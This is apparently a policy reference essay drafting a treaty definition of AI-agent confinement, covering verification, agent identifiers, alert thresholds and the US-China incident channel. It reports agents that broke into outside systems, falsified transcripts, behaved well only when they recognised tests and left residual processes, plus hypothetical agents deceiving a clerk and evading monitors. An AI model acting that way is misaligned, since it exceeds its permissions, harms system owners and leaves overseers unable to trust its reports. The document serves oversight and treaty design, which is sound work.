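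The serious objection is that compliance would depend on the behaviour the treaty is meant to control. A state that worries about agents ignoring their limits gains little from a promise that they will respect one more. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that a model may behave well only when it recognises a test, and that its written reasoning may not be what produced its decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify a rule of customary international law but then reach their answers by another method. Each government would also need to know that the other's agents were still set up to follow the treaty after the inspectors left.

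The incidents of 2026 strengthen the objection. OpenAI's agents recognised that their attack was outside their task, and Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, so a better understanding of the rules might not have stopped either of them.

Every treaty relies on the people it restrains. Armies train soldiers in the laws of war even though some will break them, and a developer can test an agent far more often than an army can test a soldier. But copies of a model are more alike than soldiers are, so a million of them may misread a clause in the same way. Training agents to follow a treaty could still prevent many ordinary breaches, particularly when an agent would otherwise not have considered the other system's owner.

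In the terms of the Cartagena debate, this training is a biological barrier. It seems right to apply the Norwegian and Swiss rule to agents too, and to count the training as a precaution only when it is combined with barriers that do not depend on the agent's judgement, such as blocked connections and withheld credentials. The training should not count as a defence under the duty of result. If an agent trained to follow the treaty misread it and broke into a ministry, its state would have the same duties as if the agent had never had the training.

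## What another state could observe and what it would be told

Under a duty of result, a state can complain about an intrusion without proving that anyone was careless, but it still has to find out that the intrusion happened and whose agent was responsible. The victim's computers hold some of the evidence, but the developer, cloud companies and the other government hold much of the rest. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, though neither appears to have published a rule on when to use it.

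### Evidence for each part of the definition

The location of the weights is the hardest thing to check from outside. Copying a file changes nothing on anyone else's computer, so a rival state would probably learn of a stolen copy only if the thief sold it or offered it as a public service. Inside a declared site, an inspector can check a copy without reading it. The developer declares a hash in advance, a short code that a program calculates from the whole file, and the program recalculates it in front of the inspector. If even one weight has changed, the codes won't match. The two states would have to examine the program together beforehand, because one supplied by the inspector might copy the weights and one supplied by the developer might print the expected code whatever is on the disk.

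A match shows that the declared copy is where it should be, but there could still be another copy elsewhere. Network records can help because model weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Sending that much data takes about five minutes at 25 gigabits per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. An unexplained transfer of that size would be good evidence of a breach, but network records would not show weights carried out on a drive.

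Whoever owns the machines has the best records of where an agent ran. A cloud company can usually tell which account rented a machine and when it ran, while the victim normally sees only the address a request came from. In the Hugging Face case, that address would have led to Modal, and Modal's accounts would have led to a customer that was not OpenAI. In a case between rival states, the victim, the cloud company and its customer could be in three different countries, and the cloud company would have to open its customer records to a foreign investigation.

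Outside actions are easier for the other state to see, because they happen on its own side of the boundary. The directory's server can log the request that deleted a listing. A telecoms company that carried the request could usually tell only that a machine had contacted the directory, not whether the agent had corrected an address or deleted a listing, because encryption hides the content of most web traffic.

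An inspector would need a developer's record of outgoing requests to trace the deletion to that developer. The full logs would expose what every user had asked for, so the developer could keep a separate list with only the time, destination and hash of each request. If the directory had saved the request that deleted the listing, the inspector could calculate its hash and look for it in the list without reading anyone else's requests. A proxy that the agent cannot alter should keep this list, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts.

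None of these records settles whether the owner gave permission. The owner knows, but an owner in the rival state might have a reason to deny having given it. The states should therefore give most weight to evidence from before the action, such as a technical block, a letter to the agent's operator or the terms on which the agent opened an account. Some of this evidence is public, but the rest is in contracts and private messages, which could reveal who does business with whom.

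The owner of a machine can see residual processes running on it, if the owner knows what to look for. The program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for commands every five seconds would have done so 17,280 times a day, a pattern that monitoring software can find. A script that sends one request a night is much harder to notice. The developer may be able to work out what an agent left behind from the agent's history and from bills for servers still running, but the history could also contain the user's private files.

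Employees may be the only source when a company or government hides a breach, for example by running agents at an undeclared site. A treaty could give them a protected way to report specific violations to an international body. Staff in a country that imprisons leakers would report less, though, so their government would look more compliant than it was. Public warnings are less useful to an inspector than specific reports. When leaving Anthropic in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). That accusation may have changed the public debate, but an inspector could not use it to identify which server to examine.

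| Part of the definition | What another state can see from outside | What needs inside access | What the evidence could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of weights | Little, unless someone sells or offers a stolen copy | Hashes, site inspections, records of large transfers | The weights and the site's security |
| Place of execution | The address a request came from | Cloud accounts and machine logs | Cloud customers and what they run |
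| Outside actions | Changes and log entries on the victim's system | The developer's record of outgoing requests | Users' requests; other visitors to the victim's system |
| Permission | Public terms; the owner's account of any block or refusal | Contracts, letters and the user's instructions | Business relationships |
| Residual processes | Programs and accounts on the victim's machines | The agent's history and payment records | Users' files; how the victim looks for intruders |

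### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier would work somewhat like a number plate. The agent's operator registers it and creates two matching keys, both very long numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret, and the registry publishes the public key beside the agent's registration number. When the bicycle shop's agent sends its correction, the operator's proxy adds the registration number, the time and a signature calculated from the request and the private key. The directory's server uses the public key to check the signature.

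Without the private key, nobody could feasibly produce a signature that passes this check. If the signature also covers the time and the destination, an eavesdropper cannot reuse it later or on another website. The proxy should hold the private key, along with the other credentials it holds, so that the agent cannot access the key.

The registration number does not have to reveal that the user is a bicycle shop. The operator could use a new number for each task, so that websites could not track a user from site to site, and keep a private list of which user each number belongs to. It would open an entry only after a genuine complaint. The states would need to agree on who decides whether a complaint is genuine, because a government could use the same list to find out which of its citizens had visited a foreign newspaper.

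A valid identifier shows only that somebody with the private key sent the request, not that the directory agreed to the change or that the keyholder was the registered operator. A state that stole a key could make a rival's company look responsible for an attack. An agent could also misuse a key, as agents at OpenAI did.

A missing identifier proves very little, because people browsing the web and most ordinary programs don't have one either. Suppose a server receives a million requests: 900,000 from people and ordinary programs, 99,990 from registered agents and 10 from agents that are breaking in. Only the registered agents sign their requests. Overall, 1 request in 100,000 is an attack. Among unsigned requests, the figure is about 1 in 90,000, so a missing signature barely raises the probability of an attack.

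Identifiers would help most with honest mistakes. If a signing proxy had handled the connection that people accidentally left open in Anthropic's tests, a company that found the intrusion could have quickly traced it to Anthropic. But OpenAI's agents attacked from a machine that someone else had rented, so no OpenAI proxy would have signed their traffic.

A website could also refuse unsigned requests to do something risky, such as delete a record. That would make identifiers more useful, but people would have to prove they were human or sign their own requests. For a public directory that anyone may edit, the loss of anonymity might be worse than an occasional bad deletion.

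### When the victim knows first

OpenAI's staff connected the break-in with their own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Until then, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it.

If the victim had been a ministry in a rival state, its government would have seen a fast, skilled intrusion from a commercial cloud service, which a foreign intelligence agency might also use. Four days is long enough for a government to blame the wrong country or retaliate, and an alert system that relied on the developer to report first would have issued no warning in that time.

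The victim's government therefore needs a way to ask the other government to have its developers search their records. It could send the times of the intrusion, the addresses involved and hashes of a few requests. A match would quickly settle whether a developer's agents were involved. If there was no match, the developer might be innocent, or its agents might have got out by a route it was not recording. The reply should then be "no match so far", which neither government should treat as a denial.

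Alerts also have to go to victims, because victims don't always notice an intrusion. Anthropic found this when it contacted the companies that Claude had entered.

### What a clean test can rule out

States could also test one another's agents before anything goes wrong. Passing a test is weaker evidence than it may seem. Let *p* be the chance that an agent takes an unsanctioned outside action in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester can exclude a given *p* at 95% confidence once that chance has fallen to 5%, which requires

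*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 35 runs with no unsanctioned actions. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 such runs, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If an agent takes an unsanctioned action in one of the runs, the last figure rises to about 47,000.

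At a rate of one breach in 10,000 tasks, a service that handled a million tasks a day would have about 100 breaches a day. The 8.2% is uncertain, because ten failures in 122 independent runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

But the runs were not fully independent. Some agents in the British exercise reused what an earlier agent had left behind, so one failure made others more likely. OpenAI's shared package store had the same effect.

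Suppose a developer reports 30,000 clean runs, in 300 batches of 100, and the agents in each batch share a store. In the extreme case, where every agent in a batch behaves or none does, the developer has only 300 independent observations, which rule out failure rates above 1%. For partial dependence, statisticians often divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the batch size and *ρ* measures how alike the runs in a batch are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, which rule out failure rates above about one in 900.

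If the developer wiped every shared system between runs, the runs would be independent and the statistics simpler. But the test would miss one of the main ways the trouble spread in 2026, because real agents share the internet and can find whatever other agents have left there.

Test conditions can also make agents look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use, for example when testers switch off the misuse filters. They can make agents look safer than they are, too, if a model behaves well because it recognises a test.

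Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A run with no open connection could not have broken into anything, so the rate was presumably higher among runs that had one. A treaty should require developers to report how many runs had a route to outside systems, along with how many went wrong.

A rival state would also worry that the developer had given inspectors a more restrained agent than the one customers use. Hashes can show that the weights match, but the harness, instructions and tools have to match as well. Testing is still worth doing because it finds faults early, but a government can't learn from it whether a particular agent entered a ministry's computer systems.

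### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have agreed in principle to tell each other about such events. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, China announced an AI dialogue without giving a date. The United States had made no similar announcement when CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. China had its own reasons to want the dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor argued that Beijing feared American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave its telecom networks exposed.

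On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not responded by the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By 24 September, the two countries had held a first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

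Each government published its own text of the result at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. The American text announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. The Chinese text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese text "in November 2026".

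According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, released hours later, never uses the term. This difference does no harm while the administration uses the term for all AI. But a later American government could return to the narrower meaning and argue that an intrusion by an ordinary agent was not an "SI incident", even though it would still be an "AI incident" under the Chinese text. Neither text defines "incident".

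The Chinese text also commits the two militaries to concluding a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the one-page statement light on details. The statement does not specify which channel a government should use if a company's agent breaks into a military network, which would be both an AI incident and a possible military crisis.

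In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he warned that their interests "will not always coincide".

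The word "serious" implies a threshold but does not define it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as Bessent described the arrangement, each government would notify the other of incidents involving its own models. Under that arrangement, a government could not send an alert until it knew the model was its own, and the channel would not have helped Hugging Face during the four days when it most needed information.

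Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding on military decisions would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

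That understanding could matter a great deal in a war, but it would not have covered the incidents of 2026. For example, OpenAI's agents were not part of a military operation when they entered Hugging Face's servers.

Neither government appears to have published what would trigger an alert. In September, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice the governments would give. In mid-November, EconoTimes found that public materials still didn't specify what was reportable, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

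Lonergan argues that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification, so it is best understood as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. That seems right, and it helps explain why no trigger for alerts is defined. A voluntary channel can start with whatever the two sides feel able to share, but if a treaty required alerts, the states would need to know when failing to send one was a breach.

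### When a state should send an alert

The case for a low threshold is that serious incidents often start small. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the main attack, OpenAI's agents used leaked tokens to set up a relay program on Hugging Face's platform. If OpenAI had investigated far enough to find the relay, an early warning would have given Hugging Face time to look for the exposed credentials. A trigger based on deaths or a billion dollars of damage would not have required a warning in May or July.

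Staying silent also carries risk, because a government that finds a foreign agent in its network will be more suspicious if the other side knew and said nothing. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack, EconoTimes reports.

Too low a threshold would make the useful alerts hard to find among the false ones. Suppose a company's agents handle a million tasks a day and breach the rules in 100 of them. An automatic monitor that catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks would produce 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones every day. Officials who received them all would soon stop reading them, and could miss a warning about a hospital.

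Embarrassment is harder to deal with because it affects the people who decide whether to report. A company may fear for its sales, and its government may not want to admit that a national champion lost control of its agents. According to The Straits Times, when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Confidential alerts would reduce the embarrassment, much as quiet diplomacy did for nuclear tests that leaked radioactive material, but they would also spare the company public criticism that might have made it more careful. A reasonable compromise would be to keep an alert private for a fixed period, provided that the owner of the affected system is told immediately.

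Alerts can also reveal secrets. A detailed account of how an agent got out of its sandbox might help a rival break in through the same flaw, and might disclose what an unreleased model can do. A victim that asks about an intrusion also reveals which intrusions it can detect. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, but warned that distrust could slow them down.

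A first alert needs to include which system the agent reached, when it did so, what it left there and how to stop it. It can leave out the model's name and the flaw in the sandbox. The sender might still be covering up a spying operation, and a short alert would make that easier. But the recipient would know where to look, which it might not have known otherwise.

The best trigger would probably require little harm but fairly high certainty. A state would send an alert within, say, 24 hours of a person confirming that one of its agents had entered or changed a system in the other state without the owner's permission. It would report trivial cases, below an agreed threshold, in a monthly count without names. Tests would not be exempt. If an agent was still active, or might have reached a hospital, power grid or military network, the state would send an alert immediately, before confirming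 the incident, and correct it later.

This rule would give companies a reason not to confirm what they suspected. The clock should therefore also start if staff receive a credible warning and fail to investigate it within a few days. If Hugging Face had been in the other state, OpenAI could not then have avoided the duty by not investigating the disallowed internet access its agents had in May.

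## A draft definition tested on difficult cases

The text below is an illustration written for this reference. It is not an existing proposal, and no government or organisation has endorsed it.

> Each Party shall keep its AI agents confined, wherever they run. An agent belongs to the Party with jurisdiction over its developer or, if the weights are public, over its operator. It is confined only while clauses 1 to 5 hold.
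>
> 1. **Weights.** Unless the developer has published the model's weights, no copy of them exists outside the sites and accounts that the Party has declared.
> 2. **Execution.** The agent runs code only in declared sites and accounts, or on machines that its user controls and has agreed to let it use.
> 3. **Outside actions.** The agent enters or changes an outside system only with permission under clause 4. Its actions include whatever its programs do later, and whatever it tries to make a person or another agent do.
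> 4. **Permission.** Permission comes from the system's owner, either directly or through an offer to the public. A technical block or a notice to the agent's operator withdraws it. Permission does not count if the agent obtained it by deception or used a credential issued to somebody else. Before acquiring an account or machine that it could use again, the agent also needs approval from a person entitled to decide for its user.
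> 5. **Residual processes.** When a task ends, the Party ensures that someone entitled to do so closes every account, and stops every program and copy, that the agent started or acquired. Any of these may continue only if a named person or organisation under a Party's jurisdiction has knowingly accepted it and is entitled and able to control it.
> 6. **Reporting.** Once a person confirms a breach that affects another Party, the responsible Party tells the affected owner at once and the owner's government within 24 hours. The same deadlines apply if staff leave a credible warning uninvestigated for three days. If the agent is still active, or may have reached a hospital, power grid or military network, the Party sends the alert without waiting for confirmation. Tests are not exempt. The Party records minor breaches in a monthly count.

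Clause 1 uses a declared list because criteria based on premises or ownership give odd results for rented machines. Its exemption for published weights applies only to that clause, so anyone who runs an open model must still comply with the other clauses.

Clause 2 allows for products that run commands on a customer's laptop. It covers only code that the agent runs itself. Clause 3 covers code that the agent gets somebody else to run.

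Clause 3 covers entering a system as well as changing it. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, recounts that Google's Gemini got into three real organisations' systems during a test in May, once by guessing a password. Google said the model stopped each time. Under the draft, each entry would still be a breach, although stopping would affect the consequences. The clause also treats an agent and its programs as one source of effects. *Kairos* (2026), a security design, similarly puts an agent's model, tools, memory and processes inside one boundary and monitors only what crosses it.

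Clause 4 relies on the owner because technical permission is not enough evidence. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under. The clause's last sentence covers owners who will do business with anyone, such as hosting companies.

Clause 5 gives permission an end date. Raftari has a similar limit in a rule for agents under test, which multiplies four yes-or-no conditions:

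Allow(*a*) = [*a* is a permitted action] × [its target is on the allowed list] × [its risk is below a threshold] × [the authorisation is still valid]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false, so one false condition blocks the action. But the testers set all four conditions, and the rule protects an outside owner only if the testers have asked that owner.

Clause 6 applies no matter how careful the developer was, because the draft imposes a duty of result. It also covers tests, because most of the 2026 incidents began during tests.

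### Loss of control, containment and rogue deployment

Most scholars who have written definitions in this area defined "loss of control", a situation in which people can no longer direct an AI system, rather than confinement. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) surveyed these definitions and found no consensus. Only some require that people have no clear way to regain control. Other industries' definitions were little help, since the phrase can refer to a skidding car or a drone that no longer responds to its pilot.

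Stix and colleagues therefore sorted events by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe harm that people can still contain, though perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as human extinction would be. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which uses these categories, describes the year's incidents as the first real cases of bounded loss of control.

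An agent that deleted a rival bicycle shop's listing would cause only a deviation, but it would still breach the draft definition. Severity is a sensible guide to how quickly a state should send an alert, but a poor test of whether an agent stayed within its limits, because the damage can depend on luck, such as whether an open-source maintainer refuses malicious code.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model departing from its authorised constraints so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the results. An operator who ordered a break-in and could call it off at any moment would not have lost control in this sense. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues help explain why in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that it is always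 relative to somebody. When an intelligence agency's agent reads a ministry's email, the agency is in control and the ministry has lost some. A treaty based on control would therefore have to specify whose control. The draft avoids this problem because its test is whether the system's owner agreed.

A Chinese-led team has a definition close to the Western ones, which is encouraging for a shared text. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as an AI system durably operating beyond effective human control, with irreversible consequences. Because such an event might become clear only when it was too late to stop, the team scores models in advance for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and skill at evading monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. Across 13 models, the product correlated strongly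 (0.84) with how often a model evaded a monitor while pursuing a harmful goal in simulations.

A government could use such scores to decide which agents need the strictest precautions, but they would not work as a definition of a breach. Because the factors are multiplied, a model with almost no misaligned motive scores near zero, and an obedient agent on an illegal errand may have no such motive.

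METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to the draft with the term "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly could have started small rogue deployments in early 2026 but could not have made them highly robust. Like the scientists' red line on copying, the definition would be weak in a treaty because it does not specify whose permission counts. It also leaves out simple programs such as the bicycle shop's nightly script.

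*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "rogue replication", which produces a population of copies that outlives its task and runs without anyone's authorisation. The copies' actions can still be attributed to an organisation that believes it has shut them down. Clause 5 applies the same view of responsibility to accounts and simple programs as well.

The choice of word also needs care. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses "containment" for what responders do after control is lost, such as cutting off networks, data centres or even electricity. A contained system may survive, perhaps as dormant copies, so responders have to remove it before they restore service. One government could therefore take a promise of containment to mean prevention while the other took it to mean emergency response. "Confinement" is ambiguous too. *APPA* (2026),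 a design for controlling the flow of information through agents, applies the word to part of a model's working text and expressly excludes external side effects.

### Eight cases

In the first seven cases the agent works for the bicycle shop. In the eighth it works for an intelligence agency.

| What the agent does | Verdict | Deciding clause | Fact an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a rival's public price page | Allowed | 4: publication is an offer to the public | Whether the rival had blocked the agent or written to its operator |
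| Answers a question on a cycling forum in the shop owner's name, as the owner asked | Allowed | 4: the forum invites posts | Whether the owner had authorised the agent to use that name |
| Opens a free account with a wholesaler, with true details, though nobody asked it to | Minor breach | 4: a reusable account needs a person's approval | Whether the owner's instructions covered new accounts |
| Rents a server with a card that the owner provided for buying stock | Breach | 4: a reusable machine needs a person's approval | Who approved the rental, and when |
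| Leaves the nightly address script running on an approved machine without telling the owner | Breach | 5 | Whether a named person knew about the script and accepted it |
| Persuades a supplier's clerk to run an "order form" that also copies the supplier's stock list | Breach | 4: deception cancels the clerk's agreement | What the agent told the clerk, and what the program did |
| Pays another company's agent, within its budget, to collect public prices | Allowed | 3: it set out to obtain only permitted actions | The exact instructions it passed on |
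| Logs in to a foreign ministry's mail server with a stolen password | Breach | 4: the ministry did not agree | Which state sent the agent |

The verdict on the free account may seem harsh, since the wholesaler would welcome a new customer. The owner can avoid the problem by telling the agent in advance that it may open any accounts it needs. Without that permission, the account adds one to a monthly total.

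An inspector who found the nightly script might still have trouble connecting it to the agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, notes that an agent acts with its user's privileges and can schedule tasks on its own. The machine's records might therefore show only that the shop owner's account created the script.

In the clerk's case, the agent needs no technical escape. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that containment can fail because people act on what a system tells them, even through a text-only interface. The draft definition would let the agent ask a clerk to run a program if it described the program honestly and the clerk had the authority to agree. The computer belongs to the supplier, so an inspector would also have to check whether the clerk had that authority.

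Hiring another company's agent is harder to judge if that agent breaks into the rival's server to get the prices. The state responsible for the hired agent is in breach. The state responsible for the shop's agent is also in breach if its agent asked for the prices by any means necessary, but not if it asked only for public prices. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that containment must account for the network around an agent, since one agent may persuade or exploit others.

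The hired agent might also bring in helpers. Takashita modelled agents that ask permission to start other agents. If each one asks to start *b* others and an approver grants a share *p* of the requests, each agent produces *bp* new agents on average. The chain dies out if *bp* is below one, but above one it can keep growing even when the approver refuses many requests. If each agent asks for five helpers, the threshold is an approval rate of only 20%. Takashita concluded that above the threshold only a limit on the total number of activations would contain the growth, so clause 4's approval of individual machines would need such a limit as well.

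The intelligence agency's agent is clearly not confined, because an order from its government does not count as permission from the ministry. States that insisted on room for espionage could add a separate exemption for operations they acknowledge. That exemption should stay outside the definition, since a government's admission that it sent an agent does not make the agent any more confined.

### A prohibited list or the user's permission

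Clause 3 forbids every outside change that lacks permission. A drafter could instead allow every change except those on a prohibited list. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) shows why a list is attractive. It begins with a principle against gross harm and evading legitimate human control, then concedes that nobody can apply such abstract terms mechanically. Its examples of workable rules include bans on transferring money without explicit authorisation and on disabling security monitoring.

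Suppose clause 3 contained those two bans, along with bans on breaking into systems, using other people's credentials and deleting other people's data. The unrequested account would become lawful until the task ended, when clause 5 would require someone to close it. Tricking the clerk would become lawful too, because the agent didn't break into or delete anything, and the clerk ran the program voluntarily. The other six verdicts would stay the same.

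The drafters could add a ban on deception once they noticed the gap, but they might notice it only after an agent had used it. Lists of prohibited actions tend to have such gaps, as Takashita's planted faults showed. A list of permitted actions may instead forbid harmless things that nobody thought to allow, but that mistake is safer when agents look for ways around obstacles.

If clause 4 required the user's permission instead of the outside owner's, it would allow espionage such as the agency's break-in, because the agency is the user. It would also allow tricking the clerk if the shop's owner approved of that way of getting the stock list. The account and the server would still be breaches because the shop's owner had approved neither, and clause 5 would still cover the script.

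A test based on the user's permission would catch some actions that the draft misses. *Sapien* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents, defines rogue actions as inappropriate ones that diverge from the user's intent. In one of its examples, an agent that could not find what it was looking for collected a site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. The draft might allow this, since a published address is arguably an invitation to write. Companies should stop their agents from embarrassing users in this way, but rival governments do not need a treaty about it.

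### Burdens, evidence and age

Businesses could reasonably complain that a treaty about shopping agents and web forms will slow ordinary commerce. But most transactions would need nothing new, because a shop that sells to the public has already given permission. Many coding agents already have similar limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex keeps network access off by default and that Anthropic's Claude Code can restrict its sandbox to a list of permitted hosts.

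The complaint is partly right, though. Small firms would have to keep records of their approvals, and a dominant retailer could use clause 4 to block a competitor's shopping agents by sending a single letter. Treating such disputes as minor breaches would not make the market fairer.

The draft is also hard to check. *Cordon* (2026), a design that examines an agent's actions before they take effect, argues that a monitor sees only part of what has happened, so it cannot reliably tell a permitted history from a forbidden one if both look identical in that part. For example, it could not distinguish two identical requests to delete a listing if the directory's volunteers had agreed to only one of them, in a private email the monitor cannot see.

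Developers can prove more about their own side of the boundary. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes the model might choose any action the harness offers, then proves that the harness lets through only what its policy allows. The paper includes a machine-checked proof for a small harness called PocketFlow. The proof does not depend on how capable or deceptive the model is, but it assumes that every outside effect passes through the harness. An exit like the one OpenAI's agents found in the package store would break that assumption. The method also does not cover truthfulness, so it could not rule out the lie to the clerk.

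An inspector might try to expose such lies by posing as another agent. Schroeder de Witt warns that this would stop working once agents could authenticate one another. The draft's provision on deception will therefore probably remain the hardest to enforce.

Age is less of a problem, because the draft contains no computing limits or banned hacking techniques that later technology could make obsolete. Its weak point is clause 5, which takes effect when a task ends, because an agent that looks after the shop's listings for years may never finish. An expiry date like Raftari's could fix this. For example, the owner would have to renew the agent's accounts and programs every 90 days, and any the owner did not renew would have to stop.

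The states could also schedule a review of the whole text. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that agreements limiting AI development run for a fixed first period, after which a new body would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke expects governments to change their assessment of AI faster than their views on most other policies. The same reasoning supports reviewing a definition, although an early review would give each state a chance to reopen the parts it disliked.

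### The case for a rule about weights alone

A more serious objection is that the states should keep clause 1 and drop clauses 2 to 5. Weights are specific files stored in specific places, so an inspector can compare hashes at a declared site without learning what any customer asked for. Nobody has to decide whether a forum had agreed to a post. The rule would barely restrict commerce or espionage by agents, so more governments might accept it.

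It would also protect against a loss that may be permanent. A developer can stop running a closed model that misbehaves, but it cannot recall a stolen copy. If a broad treaty led to many disputes about passwords and web forms, the parties might stop taking it seriously and lose the protection for weights as well.

People who work on AI see both the appeal and the drawbacks of simple rules. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, a former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. Finke also finds that the easier a condition for relaxing limits on AI is to verify, the less accurate it generally is. Finke would put accuracy first, but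 assumes that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Less worried governments might well prefer the rule that is easier to check.

A weights-only rule would allow all eight cases, including tricking the clerk and breaking into the ministry, because no weights move in any of them. As far as the published accounts show, it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It also would not cover anything done by an agent running on public weights.

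The weights rule is easier to judge when inspectors are let in, but this advantage is also smaller than it seems. A matching hash cannot rule out a second copy elsewhere. Under the broader rule, the victim of a forbidden change may find it without inspecting anything in the other country, so a state has more evidence to use when the other side refuses inspectors.

Clause 1 is worth adopting even if two governments can agree on nothing else, and they could adopt it years before the rest. They should call it a rule on the security of weights, not confinement, so that neither reads it as a promise about agents' actions. They could add clause 6 without much difficulty, with its trigger rewritten to cover unauthorised entries and changes as well as lost weights. Each government would then hear about intrusions by the other's agents even before the two had agreed to forbid such intrusions.
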